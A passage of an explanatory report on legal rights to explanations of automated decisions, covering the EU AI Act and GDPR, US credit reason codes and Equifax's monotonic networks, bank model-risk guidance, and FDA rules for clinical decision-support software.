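It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring, even though credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Borrowers have to rely instead on Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles them to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. This right covers any assessment that involves automated processing of personal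 data, even if a person also takes part. SmarterArticles reports that the right has applied since 20 November 2026.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 29 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation that postponed them to December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU only gained more time.

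The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than that of Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, and most of the Act has applied since August 2026, so a rejected applicant could argue that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them seem to be among those postponed. A company could therefore plan fairly safely for the right to apply from December 2027.

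The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package in November 2025, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The changes would have made it easier to justify automated decisions for contracts and to refuse abusive requests for access, but they would not have removed the right to an explanation. They do not appear to have become law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, still gives Articles 15 and 22 in their original form.

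### Scoring the methods

No court has yet decided what satisfies Article 86. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to estimate which explanation methods come closest. From 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 methods, they selected ten methods, each cited in at least ten of the surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after consulting the literature.

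One of the three, a legal expert, worked out which properties each article requires of an explanation. On the expert's reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include the inputs that influenced the decision and leave out those that didn't. It must also be short, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and resist manipulation to some extent. It does not have to cover the model's full reasoning.

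The overall score is the average of three ratings. SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which averages 0.80. The table compares SHAP with four other methods, using the study's ratings and formula.

| Method | What the person receives | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each input's share of the result | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
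| Anchors | A short rule that usually gives the same result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Changes that would reverse the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple formula that imitates the model near this case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues also ranked SHAP first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings.

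These numbers are expert opinions, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that they do not prove compliance. They are useful mainly for comparing methods. A method that exhibits none of the properties would be rated 1 on each and still score 0.2. SHAP's top score for faithfulness applies only to exact values, not to the usual estimates. The study also excluded inherently interpretable models, so it can't show whether a lender would do better to replace its model than to explain it.

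Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, they compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability, and found that the methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in showing how confident anyone could be in an explanation. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so.

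### A biased model with an innocent explanation

SHAP and LIME test a model on altered versions of a real case. Changing one input at a time, or mixing inputs from different people, creates some cases that could not exist, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years in the same job. A dishonest company could train its model to recognise these artificial cases and treat them differently.

Dylan Slack and colleagues built such a model in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). One version, which used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, classified cases that looked real by race alone and cases that looked artificial by an irrelevant feature the researchers had added. Because LIME tested the model mostly on artificial cases, it reported that the irrelevant feature mattered and race did not. The method also worked on the common approximate version of SHAP, though less reliably. The method resembles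 the software that Volkswagen put in its diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests.

SHAP's calculations may have been correct. They gave a fair account of how the model treats a mixture of real people and people who could not exist, but a defendant needs to know how the model treats real people.

Researchers have since found ways to counter this trick. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023) compare a model's answers to artificial cases with its answers to similar real ones. They reported that this exposed the deception and let them remove much of its effect. Other researchers use only realistic artificial cases, which are harder for the model to distinguish from real ones.

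Those defences don't help if the company manipulates the explanation and leaves the model alone. SHAP compares each person with a background sample, such as a group of past applicants, and somebody has to choose that sample. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Gabriel Laberge and colleagues chose samples that looked random but cut the apparent importance of a sensitive feature, such as sex, by up to 90%. The statistical checks didn't detect the manipulation.

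Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which seems generous given these attacks. But they read Article 86 as only partly requiring this property, so lowering the rating to 1 would reduce SHAP's overall score only to 0.73, and SHAP would still rank first.

### When several explanations are true

No lender seems to have been caught using either trick, and lenders may not need them. The applicant in the earlier SHAP example had a 30% predicted risk of default. With an average income it would have been 22%, and with an average number of missed payments it would have been 14%. If the lender refuses anyone above 25%, it can truthfully say that a higher income would have led to approval, or that fewer missed payments would have. SHAP's score for missed payments is more than twice its score for income, but the lender doesn't have to use SHAP.

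If the lender would prefer not to discuss its records of missed payments, perhaps because they contain errors, it can talk about income.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six popular explanation methods to the same models and found that the methods often disagreed on which inputs mattered most, and even on whether an input had helped or hurt. Data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to settle these disagreements and often used the method they liked best. Methods can disagree without any being wrong, since each measures something slightly different, but a rejected applicant will usually see only one method's explanation.

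In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues used this to argue that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what transparency laws are for. While an engineer debugging a model wants the truth about it, a company explaining a refusal often has an interest in giving an explanation that the customer won't challenge. The company also controls the model, the method, the settings and the comparison data. Since there is usually no single correct explanation, the customer can't show that the company picked the wrong one.

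That conclusion is convincing for a customer acting alone, but less so once a regulator or court is involved. An authority that examines disputed material under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling could appoint an expert to choose a different method and comparison group. If the expert had access to the model, they could also run the checks that Carmichael and Scheirer developed. But very few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract, so most will have to accept the explanation the company chooses.

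An inherently interpretable model would remove some of this freedom. If a lender had to publish a points table, anyone could check an explanation against it. But the lender could still choose which factor to emphasise, because the two statements about income and missed payments would be as true of a points table as of a neural network.

### Do people need the mechanism at all?

Górski argues that lawyers should ask companies to justify a refusal under legal and social norms, instead of asking them to describe what the model did. Consumers learn little from formulas and weights, so a company that supplies them can comply on paper without helping anyone, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction". The proposal follows a distinction that philosophers of science make between how a scientist came up with an idea and what justifies it.

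A justification would be more useful to most people than an explanation, but it is also easier to invent. A lender could refuse someone because of their postcode and then cite an unstable job history, which would be a valid reason if the model had used it. A good justification therefore still depends on a faithful explanation of how the decision was made. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against invented reasons.

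Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what an applicant could do with a faithful explanation. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the chance of approval, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the applicant is right that a larger request shouldn't help, the model must be inaccurate somewhere among similar cases, but it could still be right about this applicant. They reach similar results for counterfactuals and Anchors. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so such a finding gives a lender little reason to reverse a decision.

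They propose three kinds of evidence that would give it one.

The simplest case is a mistake in the applicant's data, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name. The applicant needs to see the data and find out what the model would have predicted with the correct facts. The GDPR already gives people a right to access their data, which the CJEU noted is separate from the right to an explanation.

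An applicant could also offer relevant facts that the model didn't use, much as a student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of an essay. The lender then doesn't have to explain anything, but someone has to read the new evidence and judge whether it should change the result, which offsets part of the savings from automation.

The third kind of evidence comes from training the model again. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but makes different decisions about some people. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If the data really support approval, 70 of the models are wrong. If the data support refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, if a share *p* of the models approve,

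$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \geq \min(p,\ 1-p)$$

This assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. It also makes explanations more work to produce, because the lender has to train many models and check that each is fair.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to such evidence, since it lets them state their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU has not recognized such a right. Its suggestion about varying the personal data comes close to letting people test the model, but the company would still choose which variations to report.

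Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would give that choice to the applicant. They distinguish explanations that help someone get a better decision next time from those that help overturn the last one. Telling an applicant that another internship would have led to an interview serves the first purpose but does little to reveal that the system misread a CV. They suggest letting people submit a limited number of their own "what if" questions, so that an applicant who suspects an error could test for it directly, whether the model was a neural network or a short list of rules.

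Huang and Grote report that some philosophers object to a right to an explanation on the grounds that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than the human officials and managers they replace, who rarely have to explain themselves in much detail. The "what if" proposal partly meets this objection, since a company can answer such questions with little effort and without looking inside its model. For the same reason, the proposal gives the company very little incentive to find out how the model works.

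Knowledge of a model's internals could matter most to the person affected in cases of discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to be no better than other methods at showing that an individual prediction was wrong, although they did not test this. They deliberately did not address discrimination. A model might infer applicants' ethnicity from their address and shopping habits and use it to make accurate predictions. Correcting one applicant's data would not reveal this, and retrained models might all do the same. An investigator who found the computation inside the model would have grounds to challenge every decision the model had made, but neither Article 15 nor Article 86 requires the company to look for that computation.

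## Did the duty to give reasons change the models lenders build?

Since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR took effect, US lenders have had to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. That long history makes lending a good place to look for how such a duty affects model design.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and gave refused applicants a right to know the reasons. Courts expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less, and Congress wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and improve their credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, reviewed this history in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*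 (2022).

Under Regulation B, the main set of rules, the lender must state its principal reasons and can't just tell applicants that their scores were too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to name factors that its scoring system actually used, without leaving out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders usually choose from a list of standard statements called reason codes.

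### How a scorecard produces reasons

Fair Isaac sold its first credit scorecard in 1958, so some lenders were using simple models well before they had to explain them. A scorecard is a table that awards points for each factor and adds them up. Developers usually set the points with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each factor a fixed weight.

Suppose an applicant scores 620 and the lender requires 660. The score depends on utilisation (the share of available credit the applicant uses), late payments and length of credit history. The score would be 680 if utilisation were at its best value and nothing else changed. Similarly, it would be 650 with no late payments and 630 with the longest history. The applicant therefore loses 60 points on utilisation, 30 on late payments and 10 on length of history, and the notice lists the reasons in that order.

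The industry calls this method "points below maximum". For a model *f*, the points lost on factor *i* are

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_i^*,\dots,x_n)-f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)$$

where *xᵢ\** is the factor's best value. In a logistic regression the other factors cancel out, leaving the factor's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the best value. Anyone who has the scorecard can check the reasons by hand.

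Even with a scorecard, the principal reasons depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB commentary gives two acceptable comparisons, one with the average applicant and one with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. If people who just pass typically lose 50 points on utilisation, 5 on late payments and 5 on length of history, our applicant is 10 points behind them on utilisation, 25 on late payments and 5 on history, so late payments now come first. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, and counting points below the maximum is allowed only on that basis.

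### How a network can give a perverse reason

A lender can use the same method on a neural network by running it again with one input changed, but the "best" value for that input may be absurd. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, trained a network on data from 200,000 consumers to predict defaults on subprime car loans. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, they report that scores rose with the total amount past due when they put no restriction on the direction of any input's effect.

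A network can get this wrong and still predict well because its inputs overlap. Someone with a large amount past due usually also has several late accounts. If the network subtracts too many points for the late accounts, it can add some back for the amount past due, and the total is still about right.

The problem appears when the lender writes the notice. Suppose an applicant is $200 past due, but the network would give its highest score to someone $5,000 past due. The "points lost" on this factor are the points the applicant would gain by owing more. If this is the largest loss, the notice will give "amount past due" as the main reason. The applicant will reasonably respond by paying the $200, which will lower the score.

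Regulation B probably doesn't forbid that notice. The network did use the amount past due, and the lender doesn't have to state whether it counted for or against the applicant. The commentary requires lenders to disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. Equifax holds itself to a stricter standard, that reason codes should be "logical" and "actionable" (McBurnett and Turner, 2019, *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*). That standard suits the notice's purpose of educating applicants, but the text of the rule doesn't require it.

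### NeuroDecision

Equifax developed NeuroDecision, a type of neural network, to avoid giving perverse reasons for credit decisions. When it announced a patent on the method, Equifax (2018) called explaining the basis for an outcome "a necessary regulatory requirement" and the fundamental challenge in using neural networks for credit scoring. McBurnett and Turner introduced the method in a 2015 conference paper whose title referred to the "Adverse Action Code Assignment Problem", where "adverse action" is the legal term for a refusal or another unfavourable credit decision. This is unusually direct evidence that a duty to give reasons shaped the design of a model.

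NeuroDecision imposes a monotonic constraint on every input. An input affects a network's output along many paths, each of which runs through one or more hidden units, the intermediate quantities that the network computes. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the direction of its effect. Weights of 2 and −3 make a negative path, while −2 and −3 make a positive one. In a network with one layer of hidden units, the effect of a small rise in input *i* is

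$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,c_j\,\sigma'(z_j)$$

where *aᵢⱼ* is the weight from the input to hidden unit *j*, *cⱼ* is the weight from there to the output, and σ′(*zⱼ*) is the hidden unit's sensitivity, which is never negative for the usual choices of unit. If no path is negative, the whole sum can't be negative, so the score never falls as the input rises.

According to Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice*, a presentation on UK data, developers first flip inputs where necessary so that they all point the same way. They then penalise negative paths during training and adjust the penalty until the model is monotonic. Some inputs need more work, such as credit-card utilisation, whose true effect changes direction. UK borrowers who use about 10% of their limit default least often, so Equifax splits utilisation into two inputs, one for the range up to 10% and one for the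 range above, and constrains each separately.

The result is still a neural network. A person can know which way each input moves the score, but usually has to run the model to find out by how much, because the effect of one input may depend on the others. On Rudin's spectrum, it is among the models with one light restriction, far from a model made up of three rules that anyone can read.

### What the constraint costs

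Equifax's comparisons suggest that the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly, but Equifax sells the product and ran the tests itself. The table shows Gini coefficients, which measure how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| Test | NeuroDecision | Unconstrained model | Existing scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prime, same period as training | 56.38 | 55.15 | 56.20 |
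| UK prime, later period | 56.49 | 55.40 | 55.80 |
| UK subprime, same period as training | 34.19 | 30.41 | 31.50 |
| UK subprime, later period | 30.45 | 31.05 | 32.86 |
| European personal loans | 42.1 | 42.4 | – |

NeuroDecision performed best in three of the four UK tests and worst in the other, which Equifax warned may be unreliable. McBurnett and colleagues write that unconstrained networks have done worse in every test they ran on later data, but the UK test where NeuroDecision came last is an exception. Part of NeuroDecision's advantage may come from regularisation, a general technique for stopping a model from fitting noise. Without it, NeuroDecision scored 55.17 in the first test, almost the same as the unconstrained network.

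In the last row, the unconstrained model was XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It used 80 inputs, compared with NeuroDecision's 30, and ranked borrowers very slightly better. But it gave at least one consumer extra points for spending a larger share of income on loan payments.

Equifax's most striking figure is weaker evidence than it looks. McBurnett and colleagues report that 99.79% of the reason codes from the unconstrained car-loan network differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order. But a reason code is supposed to describe the model that made the decision, so two different models can properly give different reasons.

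Another of their results is good evidence against explaining one model with another. They used a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs to explain a NeuroDecision model, and its reasons differed from the NeuroDecision model's own for 95% of consumers. One consumer had lost the most points in the NeuroDecision model for debts in collection, but the logistic regression ranked credit-card utilisation first.

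By 2019 Equifax was relaxing the constraint. McBurnett and Turner grouped related inputs, such as several measures of on-time payment, into "concepts" and constrained the direction of each concept instead of each input. They reported a substantial improvement and said that models could now use many more inputs. This suggests that the original constraint had probably made the models somewhat less accurate.

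Some bank researchers have tried to make more of the model readable. Agus Sudjianto, then head of model risk at Wells Fargo, and colleagues described a free toolbox called PiML in 2023. One of the models it supports, GAMI-Net, adds up a separate curve for each input and a limited number of surfaces for pairs of inputs:

$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_j h_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

A reviewer can plot every piece and see, for example, how much the third late payment adds to the predicted risk. The toolbox also includes SHAP and LIME, which a bank can use to explain an opaque model instead. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) say that most research still explains opaque models, and argue that this approach doesn't produce models simple or transparent enough for regulators.

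### Lenders that explain complex models afterwards

The lending-software company Zest AI defends complex models. Its *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) blames "legacy industry participants" for pushing lenders toward "so-called 'interpretable' models". Like Equifax, the company is describing its own product when it says that science and law both support its method of finding reasons and that its experiments have confirmed the method's accuracy. It distinguishes this method from problematic post-hoc methods.

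Blattner and Spiess (2023) provide better evidence in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study conducted with the non-profit research centre FinRegLab. They tested explanation tools from several companies, whose results they anonymised, and free versions of SHAP and LIME. They applied the tools to four models built on US credit-bureau data, ranging from a logistic regression with about 40 inputs to a neural network with hundreds. For each of 3,000 rejected credit-card applicants, each tool named four inputs that had driven the rejection.

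Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejections, so Blattner and Spiess checked the tools' explanations indirectly. If four inputs explain a rejection, the model should also reject other applicants with similar values for those inputs. When tools chose the four inputs with the highest SHAP values, the complex models accepted only 4% of the similar applicants on average. With LIME, they accepted 28%, not much better than the 33% for four inputs chosen at random.

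Small choices by a tool's developers could change the reasons it gave. Some tools ranked the inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could list an input that had strongly helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24% of the similar applicants.

The better tools still gave different reasons. On average, any two agreed on 1.8 of the four inputs for the complex models, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Lenders often combine related inputs, such as 30-day and 60-day late payments, before writing a notice. Grouping the inputs by type raised agreement on the complex models only to about 2.3 of four.

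Blattner and Spiess also asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Regulation B doesn't require this, but it is what many applicants would most like to know. For the simpler models, most approaches produced seven or eight suggested changes per applicant. The average was 62 for XGBoost and 137 for the large neural network, and those changes would have won approval for only 36% and 27% of applicants, respectively. When a model gives a little weight to each of several hundred inputs, four accurate reasons can still be of little practical use.

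These tests support the claim that a careful lender can find real drivers of a complex model's decisions. They don't show that the resulting notices are good, because Blattner and Spiess could not test the step from inputs to reason codes. The tests also didn't cover inherently interpretable models or the deliberate manipulation that Slack and others have shown is possible.

No survey seems to show whether lenders more often constrain their models or explain them afterwards. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that lenders do one, the other or both, without saying how many do each. A UK survey cited in IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* found that 75% of financial firms used AI and that 46% of those only partly understood the technologies they used, but it doesn't show which approach is more common either.

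The duty may have most affected lenders that never adopted a complex model. In a 2021 report, announced in *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets*, FinRegLab found that machine learning had spread more slowly in credit decisions than in other financial uses. Blattner and Spiess write that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that limited its value, because they weren't sure they could comply with the rules.

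### What remains after the CFPB's withdrawal

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. If they couldn't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, they couldn't use the model. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

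The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It was one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew at that time. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The explicit warning about post-hoc explanations is gone, but the official commentary still requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Equifax began selling NeuroDecision four years before the circular appeared, so the circular can't have prompted that design.

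### Validation at banks

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that their models are sound. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. It called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works. It also called for validation by people independent of the developers, who would examine the model's design, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and monitor it in use. Although SR 11-7 was formally guidance, banks had good reason to follow it because examiners used it.

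A validator could reject a model that would pass under Regulation B. Blattner and Spiess, citing the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, write that a developer of a credit model must in practice be able to show an "intuitive, defensible" link between each relationship in the model and default risk. A network that gave people points for owing more past-due debt would be hard to defend under that test, even if the lender's notices named the right factor. A monotonic constraint makes the test much easier to pass.

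US supervisors have since loosened their guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the principles of independent challenge, validation and monitoring, but states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

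The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers ordinary machine-learning credit models, which are neither generative nor agentic. If a bank used a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements, the guidance would not apply, and the bank would have to decide for itself which controls to use.

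The Federal Reserve accepts that it may be impractical for validators to examine an opaque model's theoretical construction, and suggests using interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead. A bank might therefore support a neural network by using SHAP values or by showing that a second model makes similar predictions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring guidance that Blattner and Spiess had cited.

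*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI and machine learning, with no exclusion for generative systems. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. Banks are to set explainability requirements when they develop a model, have independent reviewers evaluate how explainable it is, and review the requirements again at deployment. OSFI added guidance on explainability because institutions and others had asked for more, according to the letter published with the guideline.

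Even the Canadian rule doesn't require an interpretable model. How much explanation it requires depends on the model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. OSFI also lets banks consider "alternative controls" for black boxes, so a bank could decide that close monitoring and limits on use are enough.

### The separate effect of fair-lending liability

For decades, Regulation B also allowed disparate impact claims. A lender could be liable for using a neutral factor that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the factor served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. To defend itself, a lender needed to know what caused a disparity and whether a fairer model was available.

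FinRegLab's tests suggest that lenders may not need an interpretable model to reduce disparities, because the most powerful approaches did not necessarily depend on first explaining how the model worked. When the companies removed the few inputs that contributed most to a racial disparity, the models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated methods that built fairness into the training did better. One of them, joint optimisation, maximises accuracy while minimising disparities, which lets a lender generate a range of models and choose among them.

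The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April with an effective date 90 days later, ended disparate-impact liability under the Act. Disparate-impact claims over home loans remain possible under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's summary of the rule lists no change to the notices of refusal. Lenders now have less reason to search for fairer models, but if FinRegLab's results hold more widely, this should have little effect on whether they choose interpretable ones.

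The effect of the notices is hard to separate from that of validation. NeuroDecision came from a credit bureau trying to produce reason codes, but PiML's lead author ran model risk at a bank, which suggests that validation mattered more for PiML. Non-bank lenders have to send the same notices but are outside the bank supervisors' guidance. Comparing their models with banks' models would help separate the two effects, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

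The 2026 changes may provide another test. US banks now face looser validation guidance and less fair-lending liability, but their duty to give reasons has not changed. If many of them replace constrained models with unconstrained ones over the next few years, that duty was probably not what had kept them from switching earlier.

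## Which rules make an opaque model more costly than a transparent one?

A lender can give applicants acceptable reasons with either kind of model if its explanation tools are good enough. Rules in some other fields put opaque models at a disadvantage. In the US, medical software may be exempt from regulation as a device if a doctor can check its reasoning, and an insurer may wait longer for regulators to review a pricing model that is hard to audit. In the EU, a company sued over a product too complicated for the victim to investigate may soon have to prove that the product was safe.

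### Medical software that a doctor can check

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. Many device makers need FDA clearance before they can sell a device, and to get it they usually have to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The standard fee was $24,335 in the 2025 fiscal year, and testing can cost far more.

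The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors discuss, such as diagnoses, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
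4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Only the fourth condition rewards transparency, and a developer can meet most of it with a surface description. The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's purpose, users and inputs, then describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and list any missing data. These recommendations apply however complicated or secret the software is, and the FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer might summarise.

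One of the FDA's examples of failure is a program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users and outputs. But doctors can't tell which information the program takes from the record, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or which "key variables" influenced a recommendation. The developer could probably fix all of this without changing the model, by listing the inputs, publishing a breakdown of the data and showing SHAP values for each patient. The FDA might not accept SHAP for this purpose, but nothing in the example requires the developer to know how the model works inside.

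An inherently interpretable model would still be easier to defend. The FDA says doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to criteria in a practice guideline. A rule-based program for kidney failure can display the criterion next to the test result that met it, but a neural network has no such criterion to display.

But transparency alone doesn't qualify a program for the exemption. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it consists of three rules printed on the screen, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to check them. A simple formula that reads an electrocardiogram is a device because it analyses a signal. About three-quarters of the AI devices on the FDA's public list in 2025 were for radiology, where software that reads scans can't qualify for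 the exemption. The exemption therefore encourages transparency only in software for less urgent decisions that rely on written records.

Within that area, the choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of model. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against an otherwise qualifying program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program becomes a device if its developer adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction. Trained models are often useful because they find patterns that nobody has explained, and a developer who wants the exemption has to do without some of them.

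The 2026 revision made the exemption more valuable. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation generally failed the third condition. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth, but still didn't define "time critical".

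No study seems to have counted the products that developers redesigned to qualify for the exemption, and such a count would be hard to do because developers who think their software is exempt don't have to notify the FDA. Many of the obvious changes, such as listing several options instead of one or adding a panel of inputs, would change the display but not the model.

Language models are harder to exempt. Gary Weissman and colleagues (2025) found in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that two popular models readily gave device-like advice across a range of medical scenarios. A developer can't make a chatbot exempt just by adding citations, because it may answer a question about screening and then one about a heart attack.

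### What the public learns about cleared devices

A company that can't or won't meet the conditions can keep its opaque model and seek clearance. Clearance, much like drug approval, depends mainly on evidence about safety and performance, and the public sees only a summary.

Those summaries often contain very little. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the developers had reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on previously collected data. The summaries of 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, although a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different scanners or patients.

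A larger review, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information about their data, models and performance, and found an average score of 3.3. More than half of the devices' summaries included no performance figure. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

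FDA reviewers may have seen much more than these summaries contain, so a low score doesn't mean that a company failed to test its device. But doctors choosing between two cleared devices mostly can't tell from the summaries which one is easier to understand, and this weakens any commercial reward for making an understandable device.

### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals also use predictive tools that come with their electronic record systems, and these have not always gone through the FDA. One was a sepsis warning from Epic, a large US supplier of medical record systems. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital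 stays. It ranked patients by risk much less accurately than Epic had reported.

Epic's model was a logistic regression, like many credit scorecards, so a person could in principle have followed it. The main obstacle for hospitals was that Epic kept the model proprietary, and Dun & Bradstreet's customer may have faced the same obstacle.

A federal rule known as HTI-1, meant to give hospitals more information, has required companies since the start of 2025 to describe the predictive tools they include in certified record systems (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The rule lists 31 items for each tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic data. The software must give users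 access to a plain-language version of this information. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified systems, according to an article in the National Law Review.

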